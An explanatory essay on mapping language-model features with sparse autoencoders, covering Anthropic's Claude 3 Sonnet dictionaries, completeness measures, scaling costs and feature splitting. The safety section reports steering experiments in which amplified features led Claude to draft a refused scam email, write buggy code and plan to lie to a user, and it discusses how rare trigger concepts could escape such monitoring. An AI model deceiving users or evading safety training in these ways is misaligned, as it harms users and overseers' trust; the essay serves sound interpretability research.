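# What remains unknown after mapping the features of a deployed language model, and what this means for safety

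## How the features of a deployed model are mapped

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers inside it. Most knowledge about large language models comes from sending them prompts and reading the replies. This is a weak basis for judging safety, because a model's reply to a test may look the same whether or not the reasons it passed will still hold after release. Interpretability researchers hope to use the internal numbers to tell these cases apart.

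In May 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced what it called the first detailed look inside a modern language model in commercial use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its interpretability team (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted millions of units from the version of Claude 3 Sonnet then in public use. Many of these units respond to things a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in computer code, or flattery. The conclusions the team could draw depend on how the extraction works.

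### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation is a vector, which can be pictured as a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

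Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Each neuron in the MLP is a single number, computed by taking a weighted sum of inputs and passing it through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small transformer with a single layer and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who knows that this neuron is active learns little about the text the model is processing. The method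 sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons that detect curves.

The residual stream is even harder to interpret. In theory, its individual coordinates have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights and end up with the same model. (In practice, some coordinates are special, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to a detail of Adam, a standard training algorithm.) So researchers have to look for meaningful directions among infinitely many candidates.

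### Two hypotheses about directions

The search rests on two assumptions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out at length. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and when several concepts are present, their vectors add. The best-known evidence predates the transformer and comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a single word. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if the space had one direction for gender and another for royalty.

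The way networks compute is also a reason to expect concepts to be represented as directions in the activations. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron can pick out a direction in a single step. If a concept were represented in a more complicated way, later layers would need several steps to extract it.

A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, and a large language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents them with directions that are almost at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with *n*. The drawback is interference, in which the presence of one concept makes others with overlapping directions appear slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues argue that interference does little harm when concepts are sparse, meaning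 that each is absent from nearly every token, because two overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

A single number can represent two rare concepts if one pushes it up from zero and the other pushes it down. A ReLU, which keeps only the positive part, recovers the first concept almost perfectly, and a ReLU applied to the negated number recovers the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that a purely linear readout can recover at most half the variance of each concept, while the ReLU readout's score approaches 100% as the concepts become rarer. The survey therefore defines superposition as the case where concepts' directions overlap but a decoder of a stated kind can still recover each value to a stated accuracy.

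Small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five artificial quantities in two dimensions. When the quantities were usually nonzero, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each quantity was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

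That establishes that superposition can happen, but not that it happens in a large language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem because, as Shi and colleagues point out, rotating a set of perpendicular directions away from the neuron axes produces polysemantic neurons even though the directions don't overlap.

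Bricken and colleagues describe another way the same result can arise. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and receives four kinds of context, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore pushes the neuron to respond to two contexts, even without superposition. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues described features and superposition as a useful but little-tested working theory, and thought a variant with curved, higher-dimensional structures was plausible.

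### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, every activation is a sum of a few vectors from a very large set, and the task is to find that set. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for it, a small separate network that learns to reconstruct the larger model's activations. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

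Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for dictionary learning but settled on the SAE, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also chose it because a stronger algorithm might extract information from the activations that the model itself cannot. An SAE is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should be roughly as powerful as one.

The SAE takes in one activation, the vector **x**. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study the team first rescaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, then computes a strength for each of *F* features:

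$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of learned weights for feature *i*, the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and *bᵢ* is a learned offset, usefully negative when the feature should ignore weak matches. ReLU sets the strength to zero whenever the sum comes out negative. The second half, the decoder, builds an approximation of the original vector:

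$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each feature has its own direction **d**ᵢ in activation space. The decoder multiplies that direction by the feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds a fixed vector **c** that is the same for every token. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \big( R + \lambda P \big), \qquad R = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2, \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

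The average is over many activations, and double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term, *R*, is the squared reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second, λ*P*, is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features the SAE uses. The researchers choose λ, which sets the weight of the penalty. With more features than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild an activation exactly, most of them using many features at once, and the penalty pushes the SAE towards solutions with only a few. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of its direction, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

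In an invented example of the arithmetic, activations have only two dimensions and the dictionary has three features: "bridge" with direction (1, 0), "California" with direction (0, 1) and "cooking" with direction (−0.6, −0.8). All three directions have length 1. The encoder weights equal the directions, every offset is −0.1 and **c** is zero. The input is the activation (3.1, 2.1).

- "Bridge" gets the strength 3.1 − 0.1 = 3.0.
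- "California" gets 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0.
- "Cooking" gets −1.86 − 1.68 − 0.1 = −3.64, which ReLU turns into 0.

The decoder returns 3.0 × (1, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 1) = (3.0, 2.0). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 5.0 = 1.00, so the loss is 1.02. A perfect reconstruction, with strengths 3.1 and 2.1, would have no error but a penalty of 1.04, so its loss would be higher. The SAE therefore minimizes its loss by setting the strengths slightly too low. Templeton and colleagues called this systematic underestimate shrinkage and believed it significantly harmed their dictionaries.

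The loss above is now outdated, although the general scheme of encoder, sparse strengths and decoder remains. A later update in Transformer Circuits Thread, the series in which Anthropic's team publishes its research, confirmed a significant benefit from moving to other designs. One of these is the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number *K* of features per token and so needs no L1 penalty.

SAE training uses no human labels or list of concepts. People or other models add labels such as "bridge" afterwards, when they look at what makes a feature active. Templeton and colleagues wanted interpretable features but acknowledged that they had no ground truth to optimise, so their loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability.

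Many papers use the word "feature" both for a unit of the learned dictionary and for whatever the network itself is supposed to represent, which causes some confusion. From here on, "feature" means only a unit of the dictionary, and "internal variable" means a quantity that the model itself computes with. Whether a given feature matches an internal variable has to be checked.

### What the team did with Claude 3 Sonnet

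The study covered only the residual stream at the middle layer. The team chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP layers, so training takes less compute, and because it adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, which should help with concepts that the model spreads over several layers. They chose the middle layer because it seemed a likely place for abstract concepts, between reading the input and choosing the next word.

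The team trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the model's activations from text resembling its pretraining data. That text contained no images and none of the chat-style dialogue on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. To decide how to allocate compute, the team first did many smaller training runs and found that the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. Developers use similar regularities to plan the training of language models.

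In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, meaning their spread around the mean. Up to about a third of the variance was therefore left in the reconstruction error, where no feature accounts for it. The team counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live features out of 34 million, and the lower number is the better measure of the map's size. The team expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead features.

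This seems to have improved on reading neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE was finding something other than single neurons. The team also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use them to predict when each would be active. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable by this test.

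### The Golden Gate Bridge

In the largest dictionary, the strongest activations of one now-famous feature are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. In each of the several languages the team tried, it was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. It activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

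To quantify this, the team asked Claude 3 Opus to rate roughly 1,000 activations from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for text that the description fits cleanly. Strong activations scored high and weak ones lower. These ratings measure whether the text refers to the bridge when the feature is active. The team found it much harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the text refers to the bridge, and mostly left that for later.

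The researchers then steered the model, which means changing a direction in its activations to change its behaviour. At every token, they split the activation into the part that the SAE rebuilds and the error that it leaves. They fixed the chosen feature at a value they picked in the rebuilt part, then added the error back unchanged. The later layers used the altered activation as their input.

When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was an AI and had none. With the bridge feature fixed at ten times the highest value seen in the training data, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". It also brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours as a public demonstration called *Golden Gate Claude*.

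The authors took results like this as compelling evidence that their descriptions matched how the model uses the features. The results do offer some support, because the authors based the description on texts in which the feature was active and then tested it on prompts in which it was not. But interesting effects typically required pushing a feature outside its observed range, perhaps, the authors suspected, because related features normally rise together and they were moving only one. Values around a hundred times the maximum typically reduced the output to nonsense, such as endless repetition of a single token. An experiment at ten times the maximum shows that the direction can drive the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

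### Features that might matter for safety

The team was more interested in features related to harm than in the bridge feature. They searched the dictionaries with targeted prompts and found features for security holes and backdoors in code, bias and slurs, sycophantic praise, scam emails, biological weapons, and deception, manipulation and seizing power. One feature responds to people who hide their strength and bide their time, and another to betrayals that come once the victim can no longer do anything about them.

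These features could also steer the model. Setting the unsafe-code feature to five times its maximum made Claude write a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug. Raising the scam-email feature made it draft a scam that it would ordinarily have refused to write because of its safety training. Raising a secrecy feature to five times its maximum led it to plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

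In one experiment, researchers asked the model to "forget" a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word remains in its context. The model replied that it had forgotten the word. A feature for inner conflict was active just before that reply, and raising the feature to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not really forget it. The experiment used a single prompt, so it is little more than an illustration.

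The researchers warned that finding a feature for treachery does not show that the model has a capacity for it, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Any model that learns from a broad sample of human writing will have met many traitors, flatterers and killer robots, and it would be odd if it had no way to represent them. When the researchers asked Claude about itself, features for ghosts, robots and AI that escapes human control became active. They noted that a model might well use a harmful-AI feature while explaining that its training made it harmless. They thought it was worth studying when such features become active, but they had barely begun that work.

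A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one concept in a model's activations. In an ablation, researchers set a feature or another component to zero to see how the output changes. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out part of the model's computation.

A dictionary can reveal features nobody thought to ask about, such as the inner-conflict feature, whereas a probe's maker must know in advance what to look for. Ablating a feature gives a better idea of how much it matters to an answer than measuring its activity does. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The five features whose ablation most weakened the correct answer, Sacramento, were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which look very much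 like steps in a chain of reasoning. Yet the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers acknowledged that the example was somewhat cherry-picked.

### What the authors left open

The paper and Anthropic's announcement both describe problems that the map did not solve. The first is that it is incomplete. The researchers thought it quite likely that they would need to find orders of magnitude more features to have them all, even at the one layer they studied, and that finding the rest with the same method would take far more compute than training the model had.

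The second point is that a list of what a model represents does not explain how the model uses those representations. Explaining that would require identifying the circuits in which the features take part. In the abstract attached to the May 2026 version, Templeton and colleagues repeat both points, describing the set of features as incomplete and conceding that rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computation are lacking.

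The third problem is whether mapping features makes a model safer. The team found many features that could plausibly help, but wrote that it had not shown any of them to be useful for safety.

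## How much of the model a feature dictionary captures

Templeton and colleagues called their set of features incomplete, which could mean three things. The model may represent concepts that have no feature in the dictionary. The activations rebuilt from the features may differ from the real ones. Or the model may predict text less well when it runs on the rebuilt activations. Researchers measure each of these separately. A dictionary can score well on one measure and badly on another, so a claim that it captures 98% of a model means very little unless the measure is specified.

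### Three measures of completeness

Concept coverage is the most intuitive of the three measures. Researchers list concepts that the model can demonstrably use and count how many have their own feature. The result depends on which concepts are listed and on someone's judgement of whether a feature matches a concept.

Variance explained needs no list. *SharedSAE* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

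where *t* runs over tokens, **x**ₜ is the real activation, **x̂**ₜ the rebuilt one and **x̄** the average activation. A dictionary that returned the average every time would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Loss recovered measures behaviour. Researchers run the model, replace the activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones and let the later layers carry on from there. They then look at the model's cross-entropy loss *L*, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. To turn the change into a percentage, they compare it with the loss after wiping out the layer's information altogether:

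$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{wiped}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{wiped}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Some papers wipe the layer by setting its activations to zero, while others, including *SharedSAE*, replace them with the average activation. This choice changes the percentage of loss recovered. In an invented example, the original loss is 2.0, the loss with rebuilt activations is 2.18 and the loss with zeros is 12.0, so the dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss. If replacing with the average gives a loss of only 8.0, the same dictionary recovers 97.0%. The rebuilt activations raise the model's loss by 0.18 in both cases, and we can't tell from either percentage whether that is a large increase.

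A dictionary could explain all the variance and still be useless. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an SAE with infinitely many features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature per token. It would have one feature for each possible activation, so a researcher would learn nothing from it.

Milder versions of this problem probably occur in practice. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains SAEs on artificial activations made from known ingredients. When the ingredients occurred together more often, variance explained rose for nearly every type of SAE. This fits earlier findings that SAEs improve their reconstructions by mixing correlated ingredients into one feature. If that happened here, part of the increase came from features that match the individual ingredients less well.

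Dictionaries that explain similar shares of the variance can also differ in how much they increase the model's loss. Google DeepMind researchers have trained dictionaries on three places in each layer of the Gemma 3 models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of variance left unexplained was roughly the same at all three, but the residual-stream dictionaries consistently harmed the model's predictions more. A likely reason is that an MLP's output is only one contribution among many, while nearly all the information that later layers have about the earlier text passes through the residual stream.

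### The test for named concepts

To test concept coverage directly, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to, and a human rater judged whether the explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. The rater was fairly strict, failing an explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman but narrowly passing one that said "especially" Feynman.

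Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary.

That figure is rough because the test would have counted a borough's feature as missing if it came sixth on the list or if Sonnet explained it badly. But test errors alone would not explain why concepts that appear less often in text were less likely to have a feature. The dictionary almost always had features for chemical elements that people write about frequently, but not for obscure ones.

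To measure the pattern, the team took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. They simply searched for the word, so the count for "lead" the metal also included "lead" the verb. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive (not dead) features. This threshold was roughly once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million alive features, and about once in a million tokens for the smallest, which had about 1 million.

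When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. Three dictionaries from one layer of one model are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the pattern holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion alive features. The team speculated that the pattern might be connected with Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item in many kinds of data, including word counts, is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow this law and a dictionary learns them roughly in order of frequency, its millionth feature should stand for something ten times rarer than its hundred-thousandth.

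A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together specify. So replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction might not remove any information about the 40% of boroughs that lack their own features. But a researcher can't look up one of these boroughs in the dictionary and has to work out which combination of features represents it.

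### What a fuller dictionary would cost

An SAE of the standard design computes every feature on every token, so the compute for training it grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Each step uses new data, so the number of steps is proportional to the amount of data. Templeton and colleagues add a supposition: if an SAE has to see a concept some fixed number of times before it learns a feature for it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Writing *C* for compute, *F* for the number of features and *T* for training steps,

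$$C \propto F \times T, \qquad T \propto F \quad\Rightarrow\quad C \propto F^2.$$

Increasing the number of alive features for one layer from 12 million to 1 billion, about 83 times as many, would take about 83², or 6,900, times as much compute.

The estimate depends on four assumptions. The first is that the compute needed per feature per token stays constant. The second is that the proportion of dead features also stays constant, but it rose steeply as Anthropic's dictionaries grew, and a further rise would push the compute needed above the estimate. The third is that the frequency rule still holds for concepts about 80 times rarer than those near the largest dictionary's threshold. The fourth is that the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of features.

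There is some evidence against the last assumption. In Anthropic's own smaller runs, the best use of extra compute was to increase the number of features somewhat faster than the number of steps. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 until the loss stopped improving, and found that the number of tokens needed grew only as about *F*^0.65. Compute would then grow as *F*^1.65, and the factor of 6,900 would shrink to about 1,500.

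I would not rely on the lower number, because the average loss can stop falling long before the SAE has learned the rarest concepts. Gao and colleagues also note that the trend must eventually break, since there would otherwise be almost no data to train each feature.

Designs that need less compute would weaken the estimate further. Templeton and colleagues suggested a mixture of experts, in which the SAE first picks a group of features likely to matter for a token and computes only those. In the ideal case, the compute per token would stay constant however many features there were, and a billion features would take about 83 times the compute, with the whole increase coming from the extra data. They also hoped to reduce the amount of data needed with SAEs that learn rare features from fewer examples by using gradients, which measure how much each part of an activation affects the model's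 output.

Avoiding dead features also helps, but only to a limited extent. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a training term that uses dead features to reconstruct the error left by the others. Only 7% of their 16 million features were dead, by the same test that Anthropic used. That left about 15 million alive features, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size. Even eliminating dead features entirely would have given Anthropic only about three times as many alive features.

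Data is also a practical constraint. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training an SAE on activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The activations covered 3 billion tokens and took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting this much data is quite feasible, since it takes six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. But a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would occur only about three times in the collection. If an SAE needed a thousand examples of the concept (an invented figure), it would need activations for a trillion tokens, or about 11,000 terabytes stored the same way.

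### Running the model on rebuilt activations

The best-known early measurement of lost performance comes from OpenAI. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues described a TopK SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's residual stream activations over 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through the model. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline of zeroed activations.

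When the baseline is zeroing the residual stream, the SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues thought this number overstated the quality of the reconstruction, because zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They preferred to measure how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss from scratch. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both numbers are correct, but the second gives a much better idea of how much is missing, because the abilities that separate a strong model from a weaker one show up as small differences in average loss.

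Larger models also seem harder to capture. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features.

Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4 or Claude, so most later work uses dictionaries for models whose weights are public. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer, and residual-stream dictionaries of up to about a million features at four depths in each model. As expected, wider dictionaries and those with more active features reconstructed the model's activations better. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give a single figure for how much of a model the suite captures.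 It lists measuring how much dictionaries like these miss, and how much that matters in practice, among its open problems.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen team, provides dictionaries for every layer of seven models. Each dictionary has about 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. Almost all of the dictionaries have a negligible number of dead features, so that problem looks largely solved at this size. The section on training gives no figures for variance or loss, and the team justifies the dictionaries mainly by their uses, such as steering models and sorting data.

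These suites cover far more layers than Anthropic's study, but each dictionary is much smaller. If Anthropic's frequency rule applies here, which is a big assumption, a dictionary with 128,000 features would have a 50% chance of including a concept that appears about once in 128,000 tokens. Most of the world's place names are surely rarer than that.

When recent papers report loss recovered, the results look very good. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) took dictionaries from the first *Gemma Scope* (2024), trained on the base version of Gemma 2, and applied them to the 9-billion-parameter version tuned to follow instructions. Loss recovered was high on average across all layers, both on text similar to the SAE training data and on Wikipedia articles. This is useful evidence that a dictionary can still work after the model is fine-tuned, but weaker evidence that the dictionary is complete,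 since OpenAI's SAE also scored high on this kind of measure.

With 64 active features per token, the SAE in *ScopeSAE* (2026) recovered 103% of the loss, which means that the model predicted text slightly better with the rebuilt activations than with its own. The paper notes that this could be an artefact, because the method uses the next token when it selects layers. If the effect is real, the SAE must have changed the activations, since a perfect copy would score exactly 100%. It may have removed noise, or it may have removed information that the model needs for something other than predicting the next token.

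Researchers can also train for this measure directly. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their dictionaries both to rebuild the activations and to keep the model's predicted probabilities close to the originals. This encourages the SAE to use its features for whatever affects the output. Dictionaries that imitate a computation may initially do worse on this measure. *Gemma Scope* included transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. These raised the model's loss more than SAEs trained on the MLP output with the same number of active features. The newer suite reduces the transcoders' reconstruction error by adding a direct linear path from input to output.

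### What the reconstruction leaves out

If the reconstruction error were made up of features that the SAE had not learned yet, a larger dictionary would eventually remove it. Gao and colleagues found signs that it would not. Their results fitted a power law much better when they added a constant that no number of features could reduce. With *n* features in the dictionary and *k* active on each token, their fit for GPT-4 comes out, for *k* = 128, at approximately

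$$\text{unexplained variance} \approx 2.1\,n^{-0.22} + 0.18.$$

This gives about 23% of the variance unexplained for 16 million features and about 20% for a billion, which is far outside the range they tested. So a dictionary that took thousands of times more compute to train might contain many new concepts and still explain only about 3 percentage points more of the variance. Allowing more active features per token lowers the constant slowly, from about 0.20 with 32 active features to 0.18 with 128. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain structures that an SAE can't represent or, in the extreme case, plain noise.

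In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error that remains when a dictionary reconstructs an activation. They used public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and calculated the error vector **e** = **x** − **x̂** for about 247,000 activations, where **x** is the original activation and **x̂** is its reconstruction. They then fitted the matrix **B** for which **Bx** best predicts **e**, and tested it on held-out activations.

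Depending on the dictionary, this linear prediction accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, and typically for about half. A linear prediction of the error's squared length accounted for 70% to 95% of its variance. The rebuilt activations were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage alone does not explain the results. If it did, the error would be a small copy of the activation, and the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual value was about 0.5.

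The linear part of the error is what we would expect from missing features. If an SAE captures nothing along some direction, the error contains the activation's whole component along that direction, which is a linear function of the activation. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, is harder to explain by missing features.

At the middle layers studied, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same, and only the linear error shrank. At other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure. Extrapolating from these results suggests that some of the linear error would also remain in very large dictionaries.

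Larger dictionaries also did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a larger dictionary will capture what a smaller one missed.

Engels and colleagues ran several tests of whether nonlinear error is a different kind of thing from linear error, and found suggestive but not overwhelming evidence that it is. They trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error, and the differences were small. The first left about 54% of the variance unexplained and the second about 59%, and the features from the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. Another test relies on the fact that the squared length of a sum of nearly perpendicular features should be linearly predictable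 from the activation. This prediction was almost perfect for the original activations, and notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

The model still uses information in the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

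They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error with a slower but more accurate way of choosing the active features. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is not the main cause. Dictionaries for earlier parts of the model did better, with outputs that predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. This may be useful to researchers who trace circuits, since they have to include the unexplained error as a separate term. In 2025 McDougall and colleagues still listed the search for truly nonlinear features as an open problem.

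### Why rare concepts matter for safety

Variance explained and loss recovered are averages over tokens, so rare concepts barely affect them. Suppose a concept appears on one token in a million, and the squared size of its contribution to that token's activation equals the average variance of all activations. A dictionary that misses this concept loses 0.0001 percentage points of variance explained. Even if missing it raises the prediction loss on that token by 5, which is enormous, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. No researcher would notice either change, yet the missing concept could determine whether the model does something dangerous.

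Many concepts related to harm, such as lying, flattery and betrayal, are common, and Anthropic's dictionary had features for them. More specific concepts may be missing, such as a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, or a fine distinction about the model's own situation that human authors seldom need to draw. Because Anthropic trained its SAEs without chat-style dialogue, concepts that matter mainly in conversations with users could also be rare in the dictionary's training data, even if the model uses them often. Failing to find a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

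How serious this is depends on whether a concept gets a feature because of its frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's. Templeton and colleagues could not tell, because the two texts were similar. If the SAE's text determines it, researchers can train on different text. McDougall and colleagues did this for the instruction-tuned Gemma models by fine-tuning their dictionaries on the models' own replies to user prompts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) goes further and proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text might appear once in a thousand tokens of well-chosen text, and a small dictionary could then be enough to capture it. But to choose that text, researchers need to suspect in advance which hidden concepts the model might have.

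## Whether there is one correct set of features

A feature dictionary can be incomplete only if a complete one is possible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use the term "canonical units" for a set of features that is unique (no different set does the job equally well), complete, and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). If a language model has canonical units, training a larger dictionary can capture more of them. If it has none, there is no total number of features, so nobody can say what fraction of them a dictionary contains.

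### From one San Francisco feature to eleven

The smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues found that this feature splits into two in the middle dictionary and into eleven more specific ones in the largest, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

Splitting would be harmless if a larger dictionary kept every feature of the smaller one and only added detail. To check this, Leask and colleagues moved features between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, and two dictionaries from *Gemma Scope*. Adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction if the feature carries information the smaller one lacks. If the smaller dictionary already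 represents that information, the reconstruction gets worse because it now includes the same information twice.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smallest. Features below this threshold tended to improve the reconstruction. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 were mostly reworked versions of features in the smaller dictionary. Some features in the larger dictionary each resembled several in the smaller one, so features had merged as well as split.

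Merging happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when fewer features are active at once. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine features for the combinations, such as "blue square", only one needs to be active at a time. An SAE with room for nine features can therefore lower its sparsity penalty by learning the combinations, even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

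Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It approximated each direction with about four of 2,304 simpler ones. For example, it split the feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

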